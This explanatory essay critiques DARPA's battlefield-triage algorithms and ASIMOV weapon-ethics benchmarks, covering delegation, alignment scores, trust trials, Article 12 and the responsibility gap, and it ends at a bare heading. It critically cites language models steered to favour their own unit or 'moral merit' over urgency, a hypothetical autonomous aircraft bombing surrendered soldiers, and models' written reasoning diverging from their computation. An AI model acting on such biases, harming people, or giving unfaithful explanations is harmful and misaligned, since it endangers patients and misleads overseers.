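# Criticisms of delegating morally loaded military decisions to algorithms

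## What has DARPA asked algorithms to decide?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. Two of its recent programmes deal with morally weighty choices. Under In the Moment (ITM), launched in March 2022, companies and research institutes build algorithms that decide which casualties to treat first on a battlefield. Under ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, contractors have been trying since 2024 to build a test that measures how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act in it. Critics object to both programmes, and much of the dispute is about exactly what DARPA asked for.

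### Triage, and why experts disagree about it

Triage means deciding which casualties to treat or evacuate first when medics cannot help everyone at once. The Washington Post's report on ITM's launch, whose opening appears in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *From WaPo*, used the example of the August 2021 suicide bombing at Kabul airport, which killed 183 people. Hundreds needed care, nearby hospitals had little room, and someone had to decide quickly whom to help first.

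Some of the disagreement over such choices is medical. DARPA (2026) rates current methods for the later stage of triage as highly subjective, with low to moderate power to predict what care each casualty needs, in a summary of its Triage Challenge, a separate competition for tools that help medics find and assess casualties. Better sensors might reduce this disagreement, but they would not settle one between two surgeons who accept the same prognosis and choose differently because one wants to save the most years of life and the other treats the worst injury first.

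*ALIGN* (2025), a paper on steering language models towards a chosen set of values, describes a case in which a thief and the person who tried to stop the theft are both hurt, the thief more seriously. An unsteered model's answer is to treat the thief first because of the severity of the injuries. When the researchers set the same model to give great weight to moral desert, its answer for the same case is to treat the other patient first because this person has more "moral merit".

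DARPA calls such choices "difficult decisions". DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the program's founding call for proposals, defines them as decisions that have no right answer and on which trusted people frequently disagree, made amid uncertainty, time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values. They pose an engineering problem as well as a moral one, because developers normally test an algorithm by comparing its output with answers that people agree are correct. Matt Turek, who ran ITM at its launch, pointed out in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) that no such answers exist where experts disagree.

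### One seat on the helicopter

In a hypothetical case, a patrol has come under mortar fire, and its medic is with two badly wounded soldiers. One is a rifleman from the medic's own unit with an abdominal wound. The other is a stranger from an allied unit with a chest wound. Both need a surgeon within the hour, and as far as the medic can tell, their chances are about equal. The evacuation helicopter has one seat left and will leave in two minutes. An algorithm on the medic's tablet ranks the rifleman first.

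The next step depends on how much authority the army has given the software. With a human *in* the loop, the ranking is advice, and nobody moves until the medic has chosen. With a human *on* the loop, the algorithm sends its choice straight to the stretcher-bearers, and the medic can countermand it if there is time. With a human *off* the loop, the stretcher-bearers load the rifleman without anyone reviewing the choice. In decision support, the medic keeps the authority to decide. In delegation, the algorithm decides. An arrangement that gives the medic only a veto falls between the two, and it is closer to delegation the more rushed the medic feels in those two minutes.

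In the founding call, DARPA sought algorithms that could "assume human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities". It ruled out any approach that needed a human in or on the loop to make the difficult decisions, whether during the programme's evaluations or in operational use. DARPA has used similar language since. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024), a podcast page, gives the aim as algorithms "trusted to independently make decisions", particularly in battlefield triage. DARPA's *SBIR*, an August 2025 call for related small-business research on the psychology of decision-making, describes future systems that work "with, for, or in place of" human decision-makers.

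Other statements leave a larger role for humans. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek expected the research to lead both to full automation and to semi-automated systems whose users could override the algorithm. Kitware, a software company that builds ITM's algorithms, wrote in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that its technology "supports human judgment rather than overriding it". Yet Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, another account of the same work, describes the programme's second phase as "enabling human-off-the-loop delegation". Kitware's two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the first is about how armies will eventually use the software and the second is about the purpose of the research.

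Not all military triage software is designed to delegate decisions. DARPA's *Transforming Combat Casualty Care* explains that in the Triage Challenge, drones and robots carry sensors over the scene and algorithms pick out casualties for urgent hands-on evaluation by medical personnel. *ATRACT* (2026) describes a robotic triage system that follows the UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics principles, and calls it a decision-support framework and expressly not a "fully autonomous agent". An objection to ITM may therefore not apply to these systems.

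### How ITM works

DARPA proposed to score triage algorithms by comparing their decisions with people's, because nobody can score them against right answers. The idea comes from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers compare a computer-drawn boundary with the range of boundaries that the experts drew. If it falls within that range, they count it as comparable to human performance.

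For triage, researchers start with a small pool of trusted experts, perhaps three to five in the evaluations. They give the experts a series of scenarios in which they mostly must choose between a few options. From the answers, the researchers estimate each expert's decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies such as a taste for risk. Each attribute becomes an axis in a mathematical space, and the experts' positions form a distribution. The researchers then run the algorithm on the same scenarios and compute how close it falls to the experts, or to one chosen expert. The result is an alignment score, in theory from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment).

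"Alignment" and "trust" have narrow meanings here. An algorithm is aligned if it chooses as a particular person would on the attributes measured. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a human's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The programme's central hypothesis, according to DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), is that a person will be more willing to delegate to an algorithm that developers can align to them. To test this, DARPA planned to show triage professionals decisions without revealing whether a human, an aligned algorithm or an unaligned baseline had made them, and to ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.

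The attributes are not all ones that a medic would boast of. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list the four that ITM's evaluators used:

- merit focus, or how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation;
- affiliation focus, or how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit;
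- personal safety, or how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous;
- search or stay, or how far someone goes looking for more casualties rather than treating those at hand.

Kitware's software turns such a tendency into a choice. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses the attribute, and the software then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option whose rating is closest to the target person's score. In the helicopter example, using made-up figures, the model might rate "evacuate the rifleman" at 0.9 for affiliation and "evacuate the allied soldier" at 0.1. If the medic whom the algorithm imitates scores 0.8, the two ratings are 0.1 and 0.7 away from the target, so the rifleman gets the seat. If the medic scores 0.3, the distances are 0.6 and 0.2, so the allied soldier gets the seat, even though neither soldier's wound has changed.

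DARPA wanted this adjustability. At the launch, Turek argued that the makers of a self-driving car can decide in advance how much risk the car will take, because the rules of the road stay the same. Combat, he said, changes quickly, and what a commander wants varies with the situation.

The agency split the work among four kinds of team. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure human decision-makers. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the algorithms, and CACI runs the evaluations. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security and the Institute for Defense Analyses handle policy, law and ethics.

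DARPA planned two phases. In the first, lasting 24 months, teams would deal with small units far from help and align algorithms to a group of experts. In the second, lasting 18 months, they would move to mass-casualty events and align algorithms to one individual. The founding call described an imagined use corresponding to each phase. In the first, soldiers with little medical training carry software modelled on a pool of excellent triage officers. In the second, the commander of a field hospital tunes an algorithm to their own priorities and then lets it run unsupervised. DARPA said this commander would probably bear responsibility for whatever the algorithm decided. Both uses were meant to illustrate long-term needs, and DARPA told bidders not to build either one directly.

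### Where ITM stands in late 2026

The second phase began in April 2025. In August, DARPA still called battlefield triage a key use but had "just added" cyber defence, where the competing goods include keeping data confidential and keeping systems running. According to Kitware, DARPA now wants people to prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline in 85% of choices, up from 60%, a figure that McVay and colleagues report reaching with 64 military medical personnel.

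In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) also ran trials with ITM's tools in Colchester and at Brize Norton, which it described the following March in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. Military medics worked through simulated mass-casualty scenes, first on a desktop and then in virtual reality. They then reviewed the decisions of another "medic" and said whether they would delegate to that person. The researchers waited until afterwards to reveal that the medic was an AI, which they had set either to share the participant's priorities or to clash with them. Dstl plans to use the findings in its own research on how people and AI work together.

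The eighteen months that began in April 2025 ended in October 2026. The original plan allowed for a year-long third phase, in which the teams would adapt the technology for a government customer, but only if there was funding and a willing customer. It is unclear whether either has been found. McVay and colleagues mention "emergency back-up or force multiplier" among possible medical uses. As a back-up, the algorithm would presumably be used when no medic was available. As a force multiplier, it would let the same number of medics handle more casualties, which is a much more common situation and would leave far more decisions to the software.

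### ASIMOV: a yardstick for weapons

Contractors in DARPA's ASIMOV programme are to produce benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores. They concentrate on autonomous weapons because the agency regards lethal force as the hardest case. DARPA (2024) stresses that the programme builds no weapons, no autonomous systems and no algorithms for them.

The founding call, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets out how to test AI against the Pentagon's five principles, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Contractors break each principle down into things a tester can observe, then define readiness levels for it, modelled on the scales engineers have used since the 1970s to rate a technology's maturity. A weapon might be rated level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable".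 The testing happens in simulation, where contractors generate many versions of a scene and make them progressively harder, for example by cutting communications, changing the rules of engagement or having the enemy use deception.

DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks. Coverage is the share of situations that a benchmark can accurately measure. If it can measure 800 out of 1,000, coverage is 80%, which is the goal for the first phase. Repeatability is the share of nearly identical scenes that get the same score. If 30 of 50 do, repeatability is 60%; the goal is 68% in the first phase and 95% in the second. A benchmark that gave all 50 scenes the same wrong score would count as fully repeatable in this example. But the formal definition requires the "correct" level each time, which assumes that somebody has already decided what the correct level is.

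DARPA defines the "military operational values" in the programme's name as the principles, standards or qualities that people consider important and that guide what military personnel do and decide during operations. Values can meet this definition without being right. The agency also calls adherence to the commander's intent, roughly what a commander wants an operation to achieve, "a key facet" of the work. The call lists commander's intent among the things a tester might observe, alongside no-strike lists, estimates of collateral damage, proportionate force and the ability to disengage.

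DARPA also ties the benchmarks to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The harder scenarios may include orders that raise dilemmas under that law, and may test conformity with Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. Under that policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a weapon must break off or seek further operator input if it cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended. An outside group advises the contractors on ethics, law and social effects.

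The New Republic reports budget requests of $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025, which are modest sums by DARPA's standards. The agency divided the work among seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The university's team includes academics from Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Some of the contractors make weapons, as critics have noted. CoVar's contract was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024).

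DARPA planned ASIMOV as two twelve-month phases, with the option of dropping contractors between them. All seven contractors were on contract by December 2024, so the second phase is due to finish around the end of 2026. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, still describes the benchmarks as future work and lists no results. T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager, warned at the outset that the effort was "wildly aspirational" and might prove impossible.

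### The objections and the replies

Four objections recur in the debate over these programmes. If the rifleman is flown out and the allied soldier dies, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning that no person can fairly be held responsible for the death because a machine made the choice. A medic with full authority to overrule the ranking may still follow it. This tendency is known as automation bias, and the legal scholar Sara Gerke told Proto (2022) that it can be particularly common in emergencies. Medics and officers who hand over their hardest choices may lose the ability to make them, which critics call moral deskilling. Finally, a programme such as ASIMOV may amount to ethics-washing, in which an ethical score makes a weapon look acceptable without constraining anyone who builds or uses it.

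Defenders reply that the algorithms only support human judgement, so the medic still decides who gets the seat and answers for the decision. They also argue that people under fire choose erratically and with biases of their own, and that an algorithm could apply the same priorities, or the same law, more consistently.

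## Does sharing a medic's values make an algorithm fit to choose who is treated first?

ITM depends on the prediction that a medic will more readily hand a hard decision to an algorithm that chooses as the medic would. Tests on soldiers and civilians have mostly supported this prediction, although the effect is small. The trials do not settle whether the medic would be right to hand the decision over. Two of the attributes that the software can copy, merit focus and affiliation focus, are also poor guides to the order of treatment under the Geneva Conventions.

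### How the researchers test trust

The founding call takes its definition of trust from research on organisations, where trusting someone means being willing to be vulnerable to what they do, whether or not one can monitor or control them. On this account, people go ahead if the other party seems trustworthy enough to outweigh the perceived risk of the situation. DARPA proposed the alignment score as a proxy for perceived risk. The more closely an algorithm's choices match the medic's own, the less risky it should seem to let the algorithm choose.

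McVay and colleagues tested this with military medical personnel in four steps:

1. Each participant answers a series of triage questions, and the researchers score the participant's attributes from the answers.
2. The researchers pick two targets for the algorithm, one as close as possible to the participant's scores and one as far away as possible.
3. The participant looks at the decisions of the aligned algorithm, the misaligned one and a baseline that has no target.
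4. The participant rates their trust in each decision-maker, and also chooses between the aligned algorithm and the baseline as a delegate.

In the helicopter case, a medic who strongly favours their own unit would see one decision-maker give the seat to the rifleman and another give it to the allied soldier. The medic would then rate how much they trusted each.

The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Fifty-two were combat medics, and most of the others were nurses, emergency medical technicians or physician assistants. The results cover 64 of the 75. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the researchers aligned the algorithm on a single attribute and 0.23 when they used several at once. Both correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Squaring them shows that only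 about 5% of the variation in trust goes along with variation in alignment. The rest is related to something else, perhaps how trusting each participant was to begin with.

The result on delegation looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between the aligned algorithm and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time, and they were more likely to do so when it was more closely aligned.

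Both findings can be true at once. A medic who rates the aligned algorithm at 3.3 out of 5 and the baseline at 3.1 will pick the aligned one if forced to choose. If most medics have a similarly slight preference, the aligned algorithm will be chosen most of the time, even though alignment explains little about how much anyone trusts it. A forced choice between two algorithms also leaves out the option of the medic making the decision, so the 85% measures which algorithm people prefer rather than how many would delegate.

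What the aligned algorithm was compared with also matters. In *ALIGN*, from the same programme, the baseline is a language model instructed to reason from established medical knowledge. If McVay and colleagues used a similar baseline, some of the participants who preferred the aligned algorithm may have been rejecting a decision-maker that kept to medical knowledge.

### A null result, a civilian pilot and a British trial

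The link between alignment and trust did not appear in every trial. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes an ITM trial with 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. The trial covered two attributes: how strongly someone tries to save the most lives, and how strongly they favour patients likely to recover good function.

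The researchers turned each participant's answers into a probability distribution, which preserves how often the person departs from their usual choice. They did the same for the algorithm and compared the two distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each one lies from their average. Identical distributions score zero. Alignment measured this way did not significantly predict trust on either attribute.

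The team attributed this to an imprecise test. They had asked only about 12 questions per attribute, though they estimated that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50, and the scenarios had left many participants unsure how to apply their own priorities. For the next trial, they added injury-severity scores to the scenarios and showed participants the options that the decision-maker had rejected. This time, alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving the most lives, but not for quality of life. The team then rescored the same data using a new method they had devised and found the link for both attributes.

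There was a sensible reason for each of these changes. But rescoring data after a disappointing result makes it easier to find a link by chance, so the quality-of-life finding needs a new trial. The evaluation with 64 participants, which used different attributes, is better evidence for the general claim.

A pilot study with 263 civilians suggests the same. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited people with no medical or triage training through Reddit and Amazon's crowd-work site. Each participant decided four triage cases and then saw how a synthetic decision-maker had handled four similar ones. The researchers changed the details so that the resemblance was not obvious. For example, if the participant's case involved a child who would have a better quality of life after treatment, so did the matching case,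 but the child's sex, injury and accident were different. The synthetic decision-maker made either the same choice as the participant or the opposite one.

A matching choice multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 in the smaller crowd-work group and 0.15 among the Reddit users, so alignment accounted for between 2% and 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers used "alignment" in a very narrow sense, "did the agent do as I do".

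The British trial in October 2025 used two of the American attributes, merit focus and affiliation focus, and added a patient's expected quality and quantity of life. Dstl hopes greater confidence in delegating will let medics triage and treat larger groups more quickly, but its announcement included no results.

Cohn and colleagues, like Dstl, did not tell participants whether a human or a machine had made the decisions. This was sensible because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of shared priorities, and participants' general feelings about software would otherwise have affected their ratings. However, this means the trials measured trust in a decision-maker that participants could not identify as human or machine, while a medic with a tablet would know that software was making the ranking.

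It is hard to predict how much that knowledge would matter. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine and the military. They cite another in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person because they thought the AI was less likely to pursue its own interests.

### Trusted, or worth trusting?

Willingness to delegate is evidence that people trust an algorithm, but not that it deserves their trust, since they may well trust one that shares their errors. Suppose a medic habitually underestimates internal bleeding. An algorithm that copies this medic will leave the same patients waiting, and its decisions will look sound to the medic. The medic may trust it more than an algorithm that assesses the bleeding correctly.

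Some of the programme's own language conflates being trusted with being trustworthy. Cohn and colleagues write that they make trustworthiness measurable through the alignment score, which they present as an advance on relying on explanations or performance alone. But the score does not measure whether patients do well. The founding call is worded more carefully, referring to "perceived" trustworthiness and "perceived" risk and giving the aim as "appropriate" trust. This implies that trust can also be inappropriate, but a trial that records only whom people would delegate to cannot distinguish appropriate trust from inappropriate trust.

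Participants in the civilian pilot had no training, so there was no reason to think their triage choices were good. They still placed more trust in a decision-maker that chose as they had, and the correlations were close to those among military medics. If agreement raises trust about as much in people who know nothing of triage as in people who practise it, the rise in trust is weak evidence of the quality of the decisions.

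*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes making a choice, such as which path to take at a fork, from deciding how to make it. Acting on an AI's recommendation is a way of delegating the choice, and judging how far to trust the AI means judging whether it deserves to be given that choice. People facing a hard choice can also follow a rule, take small reversible steps or simply pick. ITM's trials compare one delegate with another, so they do not show whether a medic would do better to follow a protocol than to delegate.

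In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue that whether to delegate to an algorithm depends on how closely its values match those of the person delegating, how accurate its beliefs are, and what it can do that the person cannot. They show mathematically that trusting an algorithm with every possible problem requires near-perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in its beliefs. For a particular kind of problem, however, delegating can be the best choice even if the algorithm's values differ significantly from the person's, because it may know more or have better options.

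In a made-up triage example, 80 out of 100 evacuations involve two patients, one of whom plainly needs surgery sooner. In the other 20, the two patients are equally urgent, so the choice depends only on the medic's values. Algorithm A shares the medic's values completely but misreads the injuries in a quarter of the clear cases, so it sends the wrong patient 20 times. Algorithm B misreads the injuries only 4 times but goes against the medic's values in all 20 close cases.

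If researchers tested the two algorithms only on the close cases, A would get a perfect alignment score and B would get the worst possible score. Participants would probably delegate to A, even though B makes far fewer medical mistakes. When B departs from the medic's wishes, the patient it chooses needs surgery just as badly as the one it passes over.

Defenders of ITM have a good answer to part of this criticism. DARPA defines a difficult decision as one with no right answer, so there is no error for the medic and the algorithm to share. If two surgeons agree on the prognosis and differ only in their priorities, neither has made a mistake, and it seems reasonable for the software to follow whichever of them is in command. McVay and colleagues also describe their goal as AI "beyond competence", which suggests they see alignment as something to add once an algorithm is medically competent.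 Under the founding call, developers model trusted experts rather than whoever is using the software.

These replies work for the part of a decision that depends on values, but few battlefield decisions depend on values alone. The medic on the patrol could be wrong to believe that the two soldiers' chances are about equal. Turek listed subject matter expertise among the human characteristics that an algorithm might express, but none of the four attributes in the evaluation measures it. *ALIGN* acknowledges that its research did not link alignment to any outcome such as clinical benefit. Someone would have to establish an algorithm's medical accuracy separately before anyone's willingness to delegate to it could count in its favour.

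Another reason to test for agreement and competence separately is that people may check an algorithm less if agreement makes them trust it more, regardless of its competence.

### The same choice for different reasons

Two medics might both put the rifleman on the helicopter ahead of the allied soldier, one because the rifleman is from their own unit and the other because they think the rifleman's abdominal wound is bleeding faster. An algorithm that sends the rifleman matches them both. If the wounds are reversed the next day, the first medic still sends the rifleman, but the second sends the allied soldier. An algorithm that had learned only from the previous day's choice could not match both medics.

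ITM's designers have partly addressed this problem by writing questions meant to isolate one attribute at a time, so that a pattern across many answers points to a particular motive. McVay and colleagues also put participants into a freer virtual-reality exercise, where the attribute scores predicted the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. This suggests that the scores capture how people tend to act, not just how they answer multiple-choice questions. It does not show that the algorithm reaches its choices the way the person does.

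*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the software. The researchers wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert. To make a language model act like someone who cares strongly about fairness, they ran it five times with instructions to be fair and five times with instructions to be unfair. Answers from the fair runs counted for an option, answers from the unfair runs counted against it, and the software chose the option with the highest total. With the strongest model they tried, Llama 2 13B, this method produced the intended choice about 85% of the time, against roughly 50% for the unaligned model.

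The model wrote out its reasoning in each of ten runs, and a vote among the runs decided the answer. For the final explanation, the researchers randomly chose the reasoning from one of the runs that had given the winning answer. A medic would therefore see one run's justification for a decision based on all ten. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that explanations written by language models come with clear caveats.

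Kitware's later method of rating the options and picking the one nearest the target is easier to follow, since anyone can check that 0.9 is closer to 0.8 than 0.1 is. Kitware says the model also provides transparency by writing a reasoning statement for each option. But the arithmetic does not explain why the model rated an option at 0.9, and the statement may not either. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that the reasoning language models write out frequently differs from the computation that produced the answer.

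Keswani and colleagues think that, at least when the stakes are high, AI should match how people reason as well as what they choose. They asked 150 people in the United States to imagine three equally accurate AIs. One reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person, another reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and the third could not explain its decisions. In 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, medical allocation and military targeting, a clear majority preferred the AI that reasoned like a person.

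Like the ITM trials, the survey is limited because it records what people want, not what serves patients. Its assumption of equal accuracy also leaves out the hard case, in which an algorithm that reasons differently from the medic may notice something the medic missed, as Keswani and colleagues allow. Still, the reasons for a moral decision matter for their own sake. A commander can defend sending the rifleman because his wound was worse, but "he was one of ours" is a different defence, and an inquiry would want to know which was true.

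There is little evidence on whether a good explanation would help a medic notice when the algorithm had the wrong reasons. Smith and colleagues showed some participants an explanation, hid it behind a button for others and gave a third group none. Trust was lower without an explanation, but the difference could have been due to chance. They concluded that explanations help most when the participant already agrees with the choice, although their regression shows no significant interaction between explanation and agreement. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, raise the more troubling possibility that an explanation written to fit a user's own criteria may steer the user's decision even when it is inaccurate, as long as it is plausible. An algorithm that models a medic's priorities has the information needed to produce such an explanation.

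### What Article 12 leaves to the medic's values

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention protects wounded and sick members of armed forces and allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that promotes and monitors respect for the conventions, whichever side holds the wounded must care for them without "adverse distinction" and cannot give one patient priority because of nationality. An enemy with a severe wound must therefore be treated before a friend with a lesser one.

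Affiliation focus and merit focus are both hard to reconcile with this rule. Membership of a military unit is not the same as nationality, but it is not a medical reason either. Dstl illustrates merit focus by asking whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first. In wartime the attacker will often be an enemy soldier, whom the convention is meant to protect. A medic who makes the attacker wait because of the attack is using a reason that the convention excludes.

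The other attributes are less troublesome. Personal safety and search or stay concern medics' own conduct, not which patients they favour. A wish to save the most lives depends on prognosis, which is a medical matter. Quality of life is harder to classify. A surgeon may properly consider how well a patient will recover, but Cohn and colleagues warn that an algorithm aligned to someone with a strong preference for good function could give patients with severe disabilities lower priority.

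To produce low fairness, Hu and colleagues told their model to favour members of its own group and people of high social status, and added that "your reasoning should reflect your prejudices". Their instructions for high moral desert let the model withhold resources from people who were hurt while doing wrong or through their own neglect. The instructions for low moral desert let it go by medical urgency or other factors unrelated to conduct, so a medic who follows Article 12 would score near the bottom of the moral-desert scale.

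#### Describing a preference and acting on it

One reply is that ITM describes preferences without endorsing them. Real medics sometimes favour their own, and a programme that studies how people decide has to be able to record that. The low-fairness instructions test whether researchers can steer a model, and nobody has proposed using them in a field hospital. DARPA (2023) also said that legal and ethical experts would advise throughout the research.

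People in military medicine were arguing about affiliation long before ITM. Armies' rules of eligibility determine whom their hospitals will admit. The Centre for Military Ethics' *Medical rules of eligibility*, a collection of teaching materials, includes the question of whether a unit may keep beds empty for its own future casualties during a mass-casualty event. Its reading list includes the article "Caring for Compatriots. Military Necessity before Medical Need?"

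The paper *From Talk to Triage* offers a broader defence. It argues that researchers should ask whose values matter in a given setting, find out what those values are and build algorithms that can adapt to them, instead of aligning AI to one fixed set of universal values. This argument is somewhat persuasive for triage, where any single ranking of values would override the judgement of many competent medics.

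The reply is a fair account of the research but a much weaker defence of the finished product. A psychologist who finds that a medic favours their own unit has described a bias, but a developer who builds an algorithm to match that preference, and then lets it choose who goes on the helicopter, is acting on the bias. The alignment score doesn't prevent this, because an algorithm that faithfully copies an unlawful preference gets a perfect score.

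However, developers who can measure affiliation focus can also set it to zero, which is much harder to do with a medic. A lawyer could insist on this before the army fielded the system. But ITM would then be correcting the medic's values where they conflict with the law, and the medic might trust the result less, since the trials found that people prefer algorithms that share their leanings.

#### What happens when the wounds are equal

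The other reply is that the scenarios compare patients with similar injuries. Dstl says it tested affiliation "with all injuries being comparable". In one of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, an ambulance crew with room for only one patient has loaded an armed robber, then learns that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. The defenders could argue that Article 12 sets no order between equally urgent patients, so something else has to break the tie. Military medics already train for this. One of the Centre for Military Ethics' teaching cards is about how to divide a single resource between two casualties with the same triage score.

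Affiliation is not an acceptable tie-breaker, even though the reply is right that ties exist and that the convention does not say how to break every one of them. The duty to avoid adverse distinctions still applies when two wounds are equally bad, and on the ICRC's reading only a medical reason can give a patient priority. A medic who always breaks ties in favour of the home unit would be making the kind of distinction the rule is meant to prevent. Drawing lots or taking whoever is closest to the helicopter would avoid the problem.

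Not all the scenarios involve ties. In the *ALIGN* case of the injured thief, the model that gave great weight to moral desert passed over the patient with the worse injuries. Article 12 would not apply to that case, because the scene is a street crime and not a battle. If the thief had been a wounded enemy soldier, Article 12 would have applied, and the aligned model's choice would have violated it while the unaligned model's would have complied.

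This error comes from the arithmetic, so it can recur beyond the one demonstration. Suppose that, in the helicopter example, the allied soldier will die within twenty minutes and the rifleman can safely wait two hours. The invented ratings for affiliation are still 0.9 and 0.1, and the medic scores 0.8. If affiliation is the only attribute in the calculation, the rifleman still gets the seat, because his option is still closest to the target. The allied soldier's condition makes a difference only if it changes the model's rating or if the developers include medical urgency as a separate factor.

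As a remedy, Cohn and colleagues propose that personal profiles complement medical doctrine and ethics without overriding them. In practice, software could rank casualties by urgency first and use the medic's profile only to break ties. It could also leave merit and affiliation out of the profile.

That would meet most of the legal objection, but much less would then depend on the algorithm sharing the medic's values. It would still use those values to decide how to trade the number of lives saved against the severity of the injuries, how much danger to accept while treating people, and when to leave one patient to look for others. Thoughtful medics disagree about these things, and an algorithm that followed the medic in charge would not obviously wrong anyone.

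## Who is responsible when an algorithm's choice costs a life?

Suppose the rifleman flies out and the allied soldier dies on the ground. Some philosophers argue that if an algorithm made the choice, nobody may be to blame. Their argument is most persuasive for errors that no one could have predicted, and much less so when the software did what someone set it to do. Even when an error was unpredictable, someone may still be responsible for putting the software into use. In practice, the greater danger may be that the medic takes the blame for a choice the medic had little control over.

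### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument has five steps:

1. People deserve blame for a death only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or could have known, enough about it.
2. When sufficiently independent software makes the choice, none of the people who built it, bought it or used it meets both conditions.
3. The software cannot deserve blame either.
4. Nobody, therefore, deserves blame for the death.
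5. In war it is wrong to use a method that typically leaves nobody to blame for the deaths it causes.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, named the problem and analyzed the role of control. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. An owner who uses a candle in the normal way and burns the house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects that to happen.

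Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted the delay. The building's managers did not choose those settings either. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not help identify who is responsible for a particular failure.

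Matthias considers whether an expert could check each of an algorithm's decisions and take responsibility for it. The example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and Matthias points out that nobody would need the software if an expert were available. The same problem arises with ITM, which DARPA imagines being used by soldiers with little medical training, who would struggle to check the software.

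Matthias's clearest examples are systems that keep learning while in use. Triage software doesn't have to do this, and Kitware's could stay fixed throughout a deployment. But the argument also covers neural networks that have finished training, because testers can't directly read what such a network has learned and can only infer it from its behaviour. Language models are neural networks, so the argument applies to the ratings that one produces in Kitware's method, though not to the arithmetic that follows.

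Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the argument to war. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. If they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, however, the buyers accepted that risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, its makers can no more answer for its choices than parents can for those of children who have left home.
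- The commander resembles an artillery officer, who knows that some shells will land off target and answers for the decision to fire. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons, but not for one that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders would influence its choices without determining them.
- The machine could deserve blame only if people could punish it, which would require it to suffer. The suffering would have to be real enough that people who punished an innocent machine would feel they had wronged it. Sending such a machine to war in place of a soldier would merely put a different moral person at risk.

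Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to bear the blame themselves. The last step of the argument is about what armies owe their enemies. Sparrow thinks that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know why they died and who was responsible. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, but objects to weapons that make it normal for no one to be responsible for a death.

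When an enemy mortar wounds an allied soldier, a triage algorithm affects only who gets help. If the soldier dies, the relatives still seem to have nearly as strong a claim to an answer as they would if an algorithm had killed the soldier directly. Rojahn, Palu and colleagues (2023) discuss DARPA's triage research in *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* and observe that many people want to know that whoever was responsible for a loved one's death feels regret or did their best.

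### What each person controlled

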